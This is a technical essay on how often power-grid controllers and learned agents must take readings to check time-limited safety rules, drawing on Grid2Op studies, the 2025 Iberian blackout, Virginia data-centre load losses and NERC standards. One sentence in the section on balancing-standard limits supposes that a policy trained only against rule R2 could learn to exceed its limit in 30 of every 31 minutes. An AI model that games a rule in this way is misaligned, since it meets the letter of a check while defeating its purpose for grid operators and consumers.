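Shorter steps would not make the swings visible, because each step would still show a settled state. They would reveal more about slow overloads, but the engineer would have to change several settings that count steps. With one-minute steps, the overload allowance would need to rise from 2 steps to 10, and the reconnection delay from 10 steps to 50. If the overload allowance stayed at 2 steps, the simulator would disconnect a line two minutes after its first overloaded reading. The production and consumption data would also need values for every minute.

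### Recent experiments with learned agents

Marchesini and colleagues trained standard reinforcement learning algorithms on Grid2Op networks with 14, 36 and 118 substations. Each episode lasted a month, or about 8,000 five-minute steps. The table gives the highest average survival rate on four test systems, where 1 means the grid ran for the whole month. These results come from the easiest version of each task, with 50 possible actions.

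| Substations | Disruptions | Best agent alone | Best agent with a simple added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 | maintenance and opponent | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 | maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118, with batteries | maintenance and opponent | 0.07 | 0.28 |

When every line is below 95% of its limit, one added rule does nothing and the other restores the original topology. The 95% threshold matches the earlier margin LΔ for a load that changes by at most one percentage point per minute, but Marchesini and colleagues do not derive it from a rate limit.

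A survival rate is the average fraction of the month that an agent keeps the grid running, not the probability of a month without a blackout. If failures came halfway through the month on average, a rate of 0.99 would mean that 2% of months ended in failure. The best agent kept the 36-substation grid running for an average of eight or nine days.

Marchesini and colleagues also trained agents with explicit safety constraints on the 14-substation grid. Their blackout constraint forbids unmet demand and separated parts of the grid at every step, much like the blackout rule at the readings. Their overload constraint limits a total that grows by one for each overloaded line at each step, and for each line that the simulator has disconnected for its protection. This total ignores the order of events. Two isolated overloads add as much as one overload at two consecutive steps, but only the consecutive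 overload breaks the tightened rule.

The constrained agents often exceeded their limits, and they caused more severe overloads than agents trained without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. In their main results, they report overloads as accumulated penalties, which do not show how many runs broke a timed rule.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the 36- and 118-substation grids with five-minute data. During training, a large language model proposed replacements for actions that had earned low rewards, and Grid2Op simulated each replacement before the agent learned from it. The test on the smaller grid ran for ten episodes of 864 steps (three days) each. Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduced both the share of steps with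 an overload and the share with a voltage outside its permitted range.

An overload rate of about 1% means about nine overloaded steps in an episode. These would satisfy the tightened overload rule if they were isolated, but two in a row on the same line would break it. The voltages are steady-state values, so a brief dip after switching would not be counted.

As described, the training method uses a network that predicts safety costs between 0 and 1, but the penalty on the policy applies only to values above 1. With these settings the penalty would always be zero, so any improvement in safety would have to come from another part of the method, such as the language model's suggestions.

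No published study appears to have replayed a learned topology policy in a dynamic simulator, which calculates how the grid's state changes over time. Neither Marchesini and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues vary the step size. If Cheng and colleagues also used a steady-state simulator, which they do not name, the same gap affects their reported probability of 0.8912.

Tools for such a test exist. *A Survey of Open-Source Power System Dynamic Simulators with Grid-Forming Inverter* (2024) describes Dynawo, which has separate modules for steady-state calculations, short circuits, and short-term and long-term stability. An engineer could take the grid's state and the policy's action at each step of a Grid2Op run, simulate the next five minutes with realistic relays, and record the most extreme value of each monitored quantity. If a relay disconnected a line, the policy would have to continue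 from the new state, because it chose its next action in the original run for a grid with that line still connected.

Grid2Op's developers list documenting a connection to such a simulator as future work. In the arrangement they describe, the simulator would run continuously but pass its results to Grid2Op only at intervals, such as every five minutes. The sampling theorems could then be applied to the simulator's signal, but the engineer would still need to save the full signal or at least record every violation.

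### A controller designed for the seconds after a disturbance

*Provably Correct Controller Synthesis of Switched Stochastic Systems with Metric Temporal Logic* (Xu and Zhang, 2021) studies the kind of motion that Grid2Op leaves out. An optimiser plans the control inputs, without any learning, so that a dynamic model of the grid satisfies an MTL rule despite random variations in the wind.

The four-bus grid (a bus is a connection point in the network) has a thermal power station with four 150-megawatt units, a wind farm with 200 turbines, and an energy storage system. One of the thermal units fails at time 0. The controller can then adjust the output of the turbines and the storage system. A nine-bus version has four loads and two storage systems, and its rule also limits the power on each of the nine lines.

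Xu and Zhang tighten each limit to leave room for the wind and for uncertainty about the initial state. The planned trajectory has to stay within the tightened limits:

| Quantity | Original limit | When it applies | Tightened limit when it begins to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation of grid frequency | ±0.5 Hz | from the failure onwards | ±0.283 Hz |
| Deviation of grid frequency | ±0.4 Hz | from 2 seconds onwards | ±0.187 Hz |
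| Deviation of turbine rotor speed | ±10 Hz | from the failure onwards | ±3.92 Hz |
| Power on each line (nine-bus grid only) | ±250 MW | from 2 seconds onwards | ±225 MW |

The rule covers the first five seconds after the failure, a sixtieth of a typical Grid2Op step. It resembles the recovery rule but also requires the frequency to stay within the narrower band after returning to it.

The guarantee is that a run satisfies the original rule with a probability of at least 95%. It comes from a bound on how far the wind can push the grid from its planned trajectory. Let α be the rate at which the wind can add to a weighted squared distance between the two, and let γ be the largest squared distance that the margins allow for. The probability that the distance exceeds this allowance at any instant up to time T is then less than

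αT/γ.

Xu and Zhang choose γ so that α/γ is 0.01 per second, which gives a bound of 5% for T = 5 seconds. Since the bound covers every instant, the guarantee holds in continuous time and needs no minimum-duration condition. All 100 simulated runs on each grid satisfied the rule.

The guarantee applies to a linear model that approximates the grid near its normal operating point, and it does not account for the approximation error. The guarantee also requires the planned trajectory to stay within the tightened limits at every instant. Xu and Zhang solve the planning problem with linear or quadratic programming, which normally enforces limits only at a finite number of times. They do not say how close together those times are or add a margin for the gaps between them. The rate-limit margin of Fainekos and Pappas could cover those gaps.

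This method is hard to apply over longer periods. If the margins stayed at their initial size, the bound on the probability of failure would grow by one percentage point per second and become useless after 100 seconds. To guarantee success with 95% probability over a five-minute step, the same calculation would require the frequency margin to grow from 0.217 to about 0.70 Hz. This exceeds the 0.5 Hz limit, so no planned trajectory could satisfy the tightened rule.

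The method also does not transfer directly to a learned policy, because its bound compares the planned run with a disturbed run that receives the same inputs. A policy that reads the grid would respond to the disturbance with different inputs. Its action is fixed during each hold, however, so an engineer could use a model of the grid's motion to apply the bound from one reading to the next, then add up the failure probabilities. If the policy acts every five seconds and each hold has a 5% bound, the total would reach 100% after 20 decisions, or 100 seconds. A useful guarantee would therefore require much smaller disturbances or much wider safety limits.

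## Records from operating grids: how short dangerous events are

Steady-state simulators leave out what happens within a five-minute step, but real grids have instruments that record it. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal went from acceptable voltages to a complete blackout within five minutes. Investigators have published the times of the main events, many to the millisecond. These records show how long each dangerous condition lasted and what a policy with five-minute readings could have detected.

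### The Iberian blackout in seconds

*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains how rising voltage brought the grid down. Equipment lowers the voltage when it absorbs reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in each cycle without doing useful work. Heavily loaded lines absorb it, and so did Spanish wind and solar plants, roughly in proportion to their output. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines absorbed less because they carried less load. The voltage rose, and more plants disconnected to protect themselves.

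In the half-hour before the collapse, operators dealt with two episodes of oscillation, in which voltages and power flows swung. They put lines back into service, cut exports and disconnected some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations stopped, but the voltage rose.

The times below come from *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators; *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica; and *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, from Modern Power Systems.

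| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 Hz, one swing every 1.6 seconds |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Oscillation at 0.21 Hz, one swing every 4.8 seconds |
| 12:32:00 | 400 kV grid below 420 kV, no notable oscillation; voltages start to climb |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips (disconnects automatically), cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16.5 to 12:33:16.8 | Plants at two substations near Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
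| 12:33:17.4 to 12:33:18.0 | Plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21.5 | Alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24.0 | The direct-current link to France opens and the grid collapses |
| 12:33:27.3 | Voltage on the Spanish 400 kV grid is below 1 kV |

About 27 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the collapse. Red Eléctrica records a gap of 27 milliseconds between two consecutive disconnections in the third group of trips.

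The overvoltage was also brief. Spanish voltages stayed above 1.1 times their nominal value for 16 seconds, according to ENTSO-E's final report, as reproduced in a Spanish blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). In Bialek's account, the 400 kV grid was below 435 kV until 12:33:18, nine seconds before it was dead, so the 16 seconds probably include places where the voltage rose earlier.

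The European incident scale counts a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. By this rule, Spain had no voltage violation that day, although overvoltage caused the blackout. The oscillations did not breach any of the scale's criteria either. An engineer who estimated the minimum duration γ from classified incidents would find no voltage violations shorter than 30 seconds, because the scale excludes them.

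When the Granada transformer tripped, in the first major trip, the overvoltage was on its 220 kV side. Red Eléctrica suspects that the transformer had not adjusted its voltage ratio quickly enough. The 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, well within the Spanish limit of 435 kV, so a proposition such as "the 400 kV voltage is above its limit" was false at that moment, and checking it more often would not have revealed the overvoltage.

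### Five-minute readings of the same half-hour

Suppose a policy had read the Spanish grid every five minutes from noon, and each reading was a set of instantaneous values.

| Reading | What it could have shown |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Normal voltage and frequency |
| 12:05 | One value per substation from the middle of a swing, somewhere between 375 and 410 kV |
| 12:10 and 12:15 | No large oscillation |
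| 12:20 | One value per substation from the middle of another swing, somewhere between 375 and 412 kV |
| 12:25 | Voltages rising, within limits |
| 12:30 | Voltages still rising, between 375 and 435 kV |
| 12:35 | No voltage |

No reading falls between the first trip and the collapse. The last one before the blackout shows a grid within its limits.

The readings at 12:05 and 12:20 fall within the oscillations by chance. The first episode lasted 4 minutes and 42 seconds, so readings taken every five minutes from a random start would catch it 94% of the time. The second lasted about three minutes and would be caught 60% of the time. Even then, a single reading of 380 kV could reflect either a steady low voltage or the bottom of a swing.

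More readings at the same spacing might not settle the question. Five minutes contain exactly 189 cycles at 0.63 Hz and 63 cycles at 0.21 Hz, so a lasting oscillation at exactly either frequency would be at the same point of its swing at every reading, and the log would show a constant voltage. The weight on a spring in the earlier example went unnoticed for the same reason.

A rate limit might have given a warning at 12:30. Red Eléctrica reports that voltages at some substations rose by about 30 kV between 11:04 and 11:09 that morning, an average of 6 kV per minute. If L were 6 kV per minute, a controller that acts every five minutes would need a margin of LΔ = 30 kV, so every reading would have to be at or below 405 kV to stay under 435 kV. Granada's 417.9 kV would have failed this test if it had appeared in a reading.

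The same test would have failed often on a morning that the operator considered normal. Shortly after 10:30, part of the 400 kV grid came close to 435 kV with no serious consequences. The rate of 6 kV per minute is a five-minute average, so the true maximum was higher. The Granada trip alone raised the local voltage from below 418 to 424 kV almost at once, which is too fast for such an average to capture.

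### The three rules on that day

A check of the overload rule alone, with its ten-minute limit, would have found no violation during the whole event. The causes ENTSO-E lists include lines that carried too little power. Imports from France surged to 3,807 MW at 12:33:19.6, but the alternating-current lines opened two seconds later, so any overload ended well within the limit. After the collapse the lines carried no current, so the 12:35 reading shows no overload on any of them.

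The blackout rule correctly fails at 12:35. Restoring supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in Spain. Cheng and colleagues' blackout lemma assumes that a blackout outlasts the sampling period, and for consumers who waited hours, this holds by a wide margin.

Readings may miss some of the outages in the same incident. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes disruptions "for a very short duration" in a small area of south-west France. Modern Power Systems puts the lost load there at about 7 MW. If a French factory lost power at 12:33 and had it back by 12:34, no reading would show the outage.

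Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* lists several Spanish regions where, during restoration, attempts to restart the local grid failed before neighbouring areas could supply it. A consumer reconnected during such an attempt may have had power for only a short time. That short period of supply would violate the two-sided minimum-duration condition, which sets a minimum length for both supply and interruption, but not the one-sided condition that the blackout rule requires.

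The result for the recovery rule depends on what counts as a disturbance. If protection equipment sets a flag at the Granada trip and keeps it set until the next reading, the countdown starts at the 12:35 reading. With T = 15 minutes, the tightened rule requires recovery by 12:45. The grid is still down then, so the check fails three minutes before the true deadline.

The oscillations are harder to handle because, if "recovered" means "the voltage is close to normal", it becomes true twice in every swing. The continuous-time rule is satisfied within seconds even though the oscillation continues, and a reading taken when the voltage is near normal also shows a recovery. "Recovered" would have to be defined by the size of the swings instead.

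None of these checks could have prevented the blackout, because a policy that acted at 12:30 would have held its action until 12:35. Human operators also ran out of time. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and manual switching was too slow to connect the rest. The gas-fired plant that Red Eléctrica had chosen to support the voltage needed an hour and a half to start. Bialek notes that about half of the shunt reactors in France can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

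A rule requiring a minimum reserve of reactive power might have given an earlier warning, because reserves can fall below the minimum while every voltage is still within limits. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves could have prevented the cascade, and the panel wants operators to see reserves in real time. Checking this rule every five minutes leaves time to act, provided the policy has equipment it can switch before the next reading.

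### Six voltage dips and the load that stayed away

A much shorter disturbance in Virginia had effects that lasted for hours. It began on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, reconstructs the event in its *Incident Review*.

The line had automatic reclosing, which reconnects a line after a fault in case the fault has cleared itself. This fault had not cleared, and the system made three attempts to reconnect the line at each end. The first attempts at the two ends coincided and the others were staggered, so there were six short circuits in 82 seconds, including the original fault. Each reduced the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds before protection cleared it.

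The six dips lasted 341 milliseconds in total. A reading at a random time in the five minutes around them would have about a 1 in 880 chance of falling in a dip, and readings taken every second could miss all six.

The loss of load was easy to see. Data centres disconnected about 1,500 MW. About 1,260 MW of that disconnected at the third dip, less than 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. NERC traces most of the loss to a control scheme that counts voltage disturbances. Typically, if three occur within one minute, the data centre switches to its backup supply and stays there until someone switches it back by hand.

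This counter is a rule with a time limit, and it acts on events that a slow controller never reads. If a policy took readings every five minutes, its data would show a large block of load disappearing but not the cause. If the policy also controlled the reclosing of lines, it would need the times of the dips to learn that a third attempt within the minute is harmful.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, reports that a 230 kV line failed at 7:56 a.m. and that protection cleared the fault normally. Data centres disconnected 2,970 MW of load. This raised the voltage, and a second group disconnected another 1,099 MW. PJM gives the overall drop in load as about 3,800 MW, while Henry's *Large Load Risk* gives roughly 3,000 MW. PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its permitted range in nine minutes.

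Sampling every five minutes could track this recovery but would still miss the fault that caused the imbalance. With readings at 8:00, 8:05 and 8:10, the imbalance would probably appear at 8:00 and be gone by 8:05, which would satisfy a 15-minute recovery rule.

Such events are no longer rare. Power Magazine cites a NERC count of two data-centre load drops above 1,000 MW in 2025, and many more above 100 MW.

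### How short the sampling period would have to be

The table compares these measurements with the theorems' conditions. For durations, the last column gives the value that Δ must stay below for every such event to contain a reading. For rates, it gives the longest Δ for which a controller's margin LΔ does not exceed a chosen allowance, either 15 kV (the distance from 420 to 435 kV) or 0.5 Hz.

| Phenomenon | Measured duration or rate | Limit on Δ |
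|---|---|---|
| Time between two generator trips, Spain | 27 ms | 27 ms |
| Voltage dip during reclosing, Virginia | 42 to 66 ms | 42 ms |
| Voltage swing of 30 kV at 0.63 Hz | up to 59 kV per second | 0.25 s |
| Upper half of a swing at 0.63 Hz | 0.79 s | 0.79 s |
| Fall in frequency before the Spanish collapse | 0.6 Hz per second | 0.8 s |
| Upper half of a swing at 0.21 Hz | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Voltage above 1.1 times nominal, Spain | 16 s | 16 s |
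| First transformer trip to collapse | 27 s | 27 s |
| Morning rise in voltage, Spain | 6 kV per minute | 2.5 min |
| Second oscillation episode | about 3 min | 3 min |
| First oscillation episode | 4 min 42 s | 4 min 42 s |
| Supply imbalance, Virginia 2026 | up to 9 min | at most 9 min |
| Data-centre load on backup, Virginia 2024 | hours | hours |
| Longest restoration, Portugal and Spain | 12 and 16 h | 12 h |

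The first row matters only for rules that mention several plants at once, because Furia and Rossi's condition applies to their propositions jointly.

The frequency figure comes from two of Red Eléctrica's values, 48.46 Hz when the lines to France opened and 47.79 Hz when a nuclear unit tripped 1.1 seconds later. Like the rate for the morning rise, it is an average, so the true limit on Δ may be lower.

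Each row describes one event or a few. An overvoltage that lasted 16 seconds proves that γ is at most 16 seconds for that condition, but the next overvoltage may last only two. Records like these can refute an assumed minimum duration but can never establish one. For that, an engineer needs a physical reason, such as a breaker that cannot close again for a fixed time after it opens.

At Δ = 5 minutes, only the conditions in the last three rows last long enough to leave any margin, and one of them barely does. All three end only after someone acts, by restarting a grid, reconnecting a data centre by hand, or redispatching power stations. Conditions ended by physics or automatic protection last seconds or less. As a rough guide for engineers using five-minute readings, "this plant is disconnected" is usually a good proposition to check and "the voltage is too high" a poor one, even when the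 high voltage caused the disconnection.

### What the instruments deliver

Control rooms rely mainly on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which typically collects a value from each measuring point every few seconds. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) commonly report 50 times a second in Europe and 30 or 60 times in North America, with timestamps aligned by satellite time. Readings every four seconds would have caught the 16-second overvoltage at least three times, but they are too slow to capture either oscillation, while PMU data show both clearly. Red Eléctrica's algorithms had used PMU data to detect swings as small as 4 kV earlier that morning.

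So the five-minute interval in the grid examples comes from how often the policy acts, not from the limits of the instruments. An engineer could keep that interval but give the policy better readings, such as the highest and lowest voltage since the last reading and the size of any oscillation. With a fast enough instrument, checking the proposition "the voltage has exceeded 435 kV since the last reading" would catch even a short violation.

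Averages can hide short periods of dangerously high voltage. If a substation is at 440 kV for 16 seconds and at 415 kV for the rest of a five-minute period, its average over that period is 416.3 kV, which looks safe.

PMUs also average over a window of a few cycles. If the window is 100 milliseconds long and weights every instant equally, a 42-millisecond dip to 30% of normal voltage appears as a dip to about 71%. A check for voltages below half of normal would miss it, even if the PMU reported every 17 milliseconds.

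After a year of investigation, it's still hard to say whether the proposition "above 435 kV" was true when the first Badajoz substation tripped. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) gives the last SCADA readings there as 434.0 kV on the outgoing connection and 430.5 and 429.9 kV on the busbars, all below the 435 kV limit. Modern Power Systems reports a value of 435.4 kV at the time of the trip, along with the panel's warning that the loss of generation may already have influenced the figure because of how PMUs calculate and timestamp their values. Red Eléctrica, which had no PMU data from either Badajoz substation, concluded that the voltage had been within limits.

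Some of the grid had no instruments. At about 12:22, demand as seen from the transmission grid rose by roughly 845 MW. Red Eléctrica attributes nearly 700 MW of this to lost output from installations smaller than 1 MW, such as rooftop panels, which it cannot observe. In the last group of trips before the collapse, the fall in frequency pointed to a loss of more than 1,100 MW, while known disconnections totaled 928 MW.

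### Lost and late readings

In the theorems, Δ has to be the longest gap between readings. If readings come every five minutes and one is lost, that gap is ten minutes. Only one such gap fits into κ = 10 minutes, so N falls from 2 to 1, and the tightened overload rule no longer allows any overloaded readings.

The strictness is justified near the gap. Suppose a line is clear at minute 0, overloaded at minute 10 and clear at minute 15, and the reading at minute 5 is lost. The overload may have begun just after minute 0 and ended just before minute 15.

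Applied to a whole year of data because of one lost message, though, the same strictness is absurd. An engineer can avoid this by using the timestamps directly. An unbroken overload always lies between two clear readings, so it is enough to require that **consecutive clear readings are never more than κ apart**, where "consecutive" ignores any lost or overloaded readings between them. For κ = 10 minutes this gives:

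| Minute 0 | Minute 5 | Minute 10 | Minute 15 | Longest possible overload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | overloaded | clear | clear | under 10 min | pass |
| clear | lost | clear | clear | under 10 min | pass |
| clear | lost | overloaded | clear | under 15 min | fail |
| clear | lost | lost | clear | under 15 min | fail |

This check is the same as Cheng and colleagues' tightened rule when no readings are lost, and it becomes stricter only where readings are missing. The last row fails even though every reading that arrived was clear, because a 14-minute overload could have occurred in the gap.

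If each reading had a 1% chance of being lost, independently of the others, two losses in a row would occur about once every 35 days. Real losses are unlikely to be independent, because readings are most likely to go missing during the events the check is meant to detect. S&P Global reported that Red Eléctrica's final data for 28 and 29 April were delayed because measuring equipment had failed when the power went out.

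A five-minute sampling interval divides κ exactly, so it leaves no room for delays. If each value can be up to four seconds old when it receives its timestamp, two clear readings that appear to be ten minutes apart may really be ten minutes and four seconds apart, with an overload of just over ten minutes between them. Reading the line every 4 minutes and 58 seconds removes the problem. A telemetry system that repeats the last value when a new one fails to arrive is also dangerous, because the log looks complete and a repeated "clear" can hide an overload of any length.

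For the blackout rule, if one reading is lost, the check is guaranteed to catch only blackouts that last more than ten minutes, rather than five. An engineer can keep the five-minute threshold by counting every missing reading as a possible blackout. Each lost message then causes a false alarm, but the check also flags a meter that goes silent because its own supply has failed.

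## Grid operating rules and the checking intervals they set

The ten-minute overload limit in the grid study came from a competition. Real grids follow operating standards with their own time limits, and some of these standards also set how often an operator must check the grid. The relationship between limits and checks differs across three NERC standards. *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) has applied since April 2024. *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* (BAL-001-2) covers the balance of supply and demand, and *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources* (PRC-029-1) covers solar plants, wind farms and batteries. The table translates five requirements from these standards, leaving out exceptions.

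| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-001, R12 | The grid is never beyond a critical limit for longer than T_v | **G**(beyond → **F**_[0,T_v] ¬beyond) |
| TOP-001, R14 | The operator starts a plan for every exceedance that its checks identify | **G**(identified → **F** started) |
| BAL-001, R2 | The one-minute average imbalance is over its limit for at most 30 minutes in a row | **G**(over → ¬over ∨ **X** ¬over ∨ … ∨ **X**^30 ¬over) |
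| PRC-029, R1 | After ten seconds of normal voltage, a solar plant stays connected for at least 0.32 seconds, even in a deep dip | **G**(**F**_[0,10] ¬normal ∨ **G**_[10,10.32] connected) |
| PRC-029, R2.5 | Once the voltage is normal again, the plant's power returns within one second | **G**(waiting → **F**_[0,1] ¬waiting) |

In the last row, *waiting* means that the voltage is back to normal but the power is not.

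### A 30-minute limit with assessments 30 minutes apart

R12 of the transmission standard covers interconnection reliability operating limits, whose violation could bring down a large part of the grid. Each limit has its own time allowance T_v, which NERC caps at 30 minutes. A 2006 NERC text, available from the standards board NAESB, already required operators to relieve such violations in "no longer than 30 minutes". R12 has the same form as the overload rule, with κ = T_v.

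R13 requires a "Real-time Assessment" at least once every 30 minutes. This is a calculation of whether the grid is within its limits now and would stay within them if a line or power station failed. Suppose T_v is 30 minutes and an engineer has only these assessments, made exactly 30 minutes apart. One sampling period fits into κ, so N = 1, and the tightened overload rule forbids any assessment that shows an exceedance.

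| Exceedance lasts from | True length | Minute 0 | Minute 30 | Minute 60 | Allowed by R12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minute 1 to 29 | 28 min | clear | clear | clear | yes |
| minute 29 to 31 | 2 min | clear | beyond | clear | yes |
| minute 1 to 59 | 58 min | clear | beyond | clear | no |

The last two rows give the same readings, so a sound check must reject both. A grid that went beyond a limit for two minutes would fail if an assessment fell within those two minutes.

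A shorter T_v makes the assessments useless for this purpose. For example, if T_v is 20 minutes, the exceedance in the first row breaks the rule even though every assessment is clear.

The proof also requires "at least once every 30 minutes" to mean that consecutive assessments are at most 30 minutes apart. One assessment in each half-hour of the clock would not be enough, because an operator could make them at minutes 1 and 59, which are 58 minutes apart.

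R13 was probably never meant to prove compliance with R12 on its own. As evidence for R12, NERC suggests a log of the date, time and duration of each excursion, which needs more frequent checks than R13 requires.

### What telemetry and alarms add

R10 separately requires operators to monitor their equipment but does not specify an interval. If telemetry delivers a value every four seconds, there are 450 sampling periods in 30 minutes. The tightened rule then forbids 450 consecutive readings beyond the limit, and the check can wrongly reject only exceedances lasting between 29 minutes 56 seconds and 30 minutes. A log that measures from the first reading beyond the limit to the first reading back within it can be wrong by up to four seconds either way, so a logged duration of 29 minutes 56 seconds or less establishes that the exceedance lasted no more than 30 minutes.

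A control-room alarm is usually a sampled check too, because the software compares each new value with the limit. The alarm reduces Δ from 30 minutes to a few seconds but does not make observation continuous. That would require a device at the substation that records every crossing of the limit.

Telemetry helps most when the limit applies to something an instrument measures, such as the total flow on a group of lines. Other limits concern what would happen after a failure, which has to be calculated. The operator learns of an exceedance only when the calculation runs, so Δ is the time between calculations. Running it every five minutes would give N = 6. The check would then allow up to five consecutive results beyond the limit, and only exceedances of 25 to 30 minutes could cause a false alarm.

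Telemetry can also fail, and R9 requires operators to report unplanned outages of monitoring equipment that last 30 minutes or more. This threshold suits a T_v of 30 minutes, because a shorter gap with a clear reading at each end cannot contain an exceedance long enough to violate R12. With a T_v of 20 minutes, a 25-minute outage could contain an undetected violation, and R9 would not require operators to report the outage.

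R14 requires the operator to start its plan for an exceedance "identified as part of its Real-time monitoring or Real-time Assessment". The trigger is the result of a check, so a log of the checks and the operator's responses is the right thing to examine, and nothing that happens between readings can break the rule. An unseen 58-minute exceedance, for example, would break R12 without triggering R14. R14 has no deadline, so its formula has none either.

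European operators also allow temporary overloads, with less time for heavier ones. Suppose a line may carry up to 110% of its permanent rating for 20 minutes and up to 130% for one minute, but never more. This makes three rules:

- **G**(above 100% → **F**_[0,20] not above 100%)
- **G**(above 110% → **F**_[0,1] not above 110%)
- **G** not above 130%

Five-minute readings can support the first, since N = 4 and the check forbids four consecutive readings above 100%. They cannot support the second if they are only true/false, because an overload of almost five minutes can fall between two readings. The third has no time allowance, so it needs a minimum overload duration or a limit on how fast the load changes. The ten-minute rule in the grid study is therefore a fairly easy case. On a line with tiered ratings, the heaviest overloads determine the sampling period.

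### Limits on one-minute averages

The balancing standard applies to *balancing authorities*, the organisations that match supply to demand in each area. They calculate an area control error in megawatts, which is roughly the difference between the area's actual and scheduled exchange with its neighbours, corrected for its obligation to help keep the frequency steady. Under R2, the average error in each clock-minute may exceed a limit for at most 30 clock-minutes in a row.

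The limit depends on the frequency. In the eastern grid it is

limit = 10·|B|·(3ε)²/|ΔF|,

where B is the area's frequency setting in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, ε is 0.018 Hz and ΔF is the deviation from the scheduled frequency. For an area with |B| = 100, a frequency 0.054 Hz too low gives a limit of 54 MW, and one 0.01 Hz too low gives 292 MW. The limit restricts only errors that push the frequency further from its schedule.

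R2 needs no sampling theorem because it is defined on a sequence of one-minute averages, which can be checked directly. The literal LTL translation is exact, and it allows 30 consecutive averages over the limit. For a 30-minute limit on instantaneous values read once a minute, the tightened overload rule would allow only 29 consecutive readings over the limit.

A one-minute average can stay within the limit even when the shortfall exceeds it during that minute. With a limit of 100 MW, a shortfall of 500 MW for ten seconds and none for the other fifty averages 83 MW, which is within the limit. If an area were 101 MW short for 55 seconds of every minute and 80 MW short for the other five, its average would be about 99 MW. It would be over the limit about 92% of the time without any one-minute average exceeding it.

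Checking the averages still rules out long unbroken exceedances. If the error is over the limit at every instant of a clock-minute, the average for that minute is over the limit too. An unbroken exceedance of 32 minutes covers at least 31 whole clock-minutes wherever it starts, so R2 forbids it. One that lasts slightly less than 32 minutes may pass. To guarantee a 30-minute instantaneous limit, a check would have to forbid 29 consecutive clock-minute averages over the limit, because an exceedance that lasts just over 30 minutes may cover only 29 whole clock-minutes.

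R2 alone would also allow an area to exceed its limit in 30 of every 31 minutes, and a policy trained against R2 only might learn to do so. R1 of the same standard prevents this. For each minute, it multiplies the average frequency deviation by the average control error, scaled by the frequency setting, and the average of these products over twelve months may not exceed ε². A minute spent exactly at the R2 limit contributes 9ε², so an area could be at its limit for at most a ninth of the year if all other minutes contributed nothing. MTL cannot express R1 because it cannot add up numbers over time.

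NERC handles missing data less cautiously than the mathematics would require. If fewer than half of a minute's frequency samples are valid, NERC excludes that minute and resets the 30-minute count to zero. An area can then exceed its limit for 30 minutes, lose its data for one, and exceed the limit for another 30 without breaking R2. A sound check of the underlying condition would count the missing minute as a possible exceedance. NERC's related standard, *Balancing Authority Control*, requires frequency meters to be available 99.95% of the time, which allows up to 263 minutes of missing data a year. If that time were split into gaps of just over half a minute, it could cause about 500 resets. Nothing suggests that anyone creates such gaps deliberately, but an engineer who uses R2 as a training or test criterion should handle missing minutes separately.

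The standard requires balancing authorities to store their data at the original scan rate for the current year and the three before it, so an investigator can recheck how a policy behaved inside each minute, scan by scan.

### Ride-through limits in seconds

Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can disconnect within milliseconds. The reliability standard PRC-029 sets how long they must stay connected during a disturbance, which engineers call *riding through* it. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved the standard in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), and HSI's *Understanding NERC PRC-029-1 and PRC-030-1* gives its effective date as 1 October 2026.

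| Voltage, as a share of normal | Wind farms stay connected for | Solar plants and batteries stay connected for |
|---|---|---|
| above 110%, up to 120% | 1 s | 1 s |
| above 105%, up to 110% | 30 min | 30 min |
| 90% to 105% | always | always |
| 70% to 90% | 3 s | 6 s |
| 50% to 70% | 2.5 s | 3 s |
| 25% to 50% | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| below 25% | 0.16 s | 0.32 s |

Most of these times, like those for riding through abnormal frequencies, are far too short for a controller that reads the grid every few minutes. A plant must ride through frequencies between 57 and 58.8 Hz for 299 seconds, one second less than a five-minute sampling period, so the whole episode could fall between two readings.

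The six voltage dips in Virginia in 2024 were all short enough that this standard would have required any inverter it covers to ride through them. The standard covers only generators and storage, so it did not apply to the data centres that disconnected, which are consumers.

The times in the table are also cumulative over any ten seconds. Suppose the voltage falls to 40% three times within ten seconds, for half a second each time. The total passes 1.2 seconds during the third dip, and the plant may then disconnect. A rule that timed each dip separately would forbid disconnecting, because no single dip lasted that long. MTL has no operator for adding up separate periods, so the formula in the first table covers only a plant that has just had ten seconds of normal voltage. Chakravorty and Pandya's logic, which can limit total times, suits the full rule better.

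The voltage in the table is a root-mean-square value, a kind of average, rather than the raw waveform. The standard forbids instantaneous trips based on less than one cycle (about 17 milliseconds) of filtering, and frequency measurements typically use three to six cycles. Checks of the rule should use windows of similar length, since a longer one can make a deep dip look shallow.

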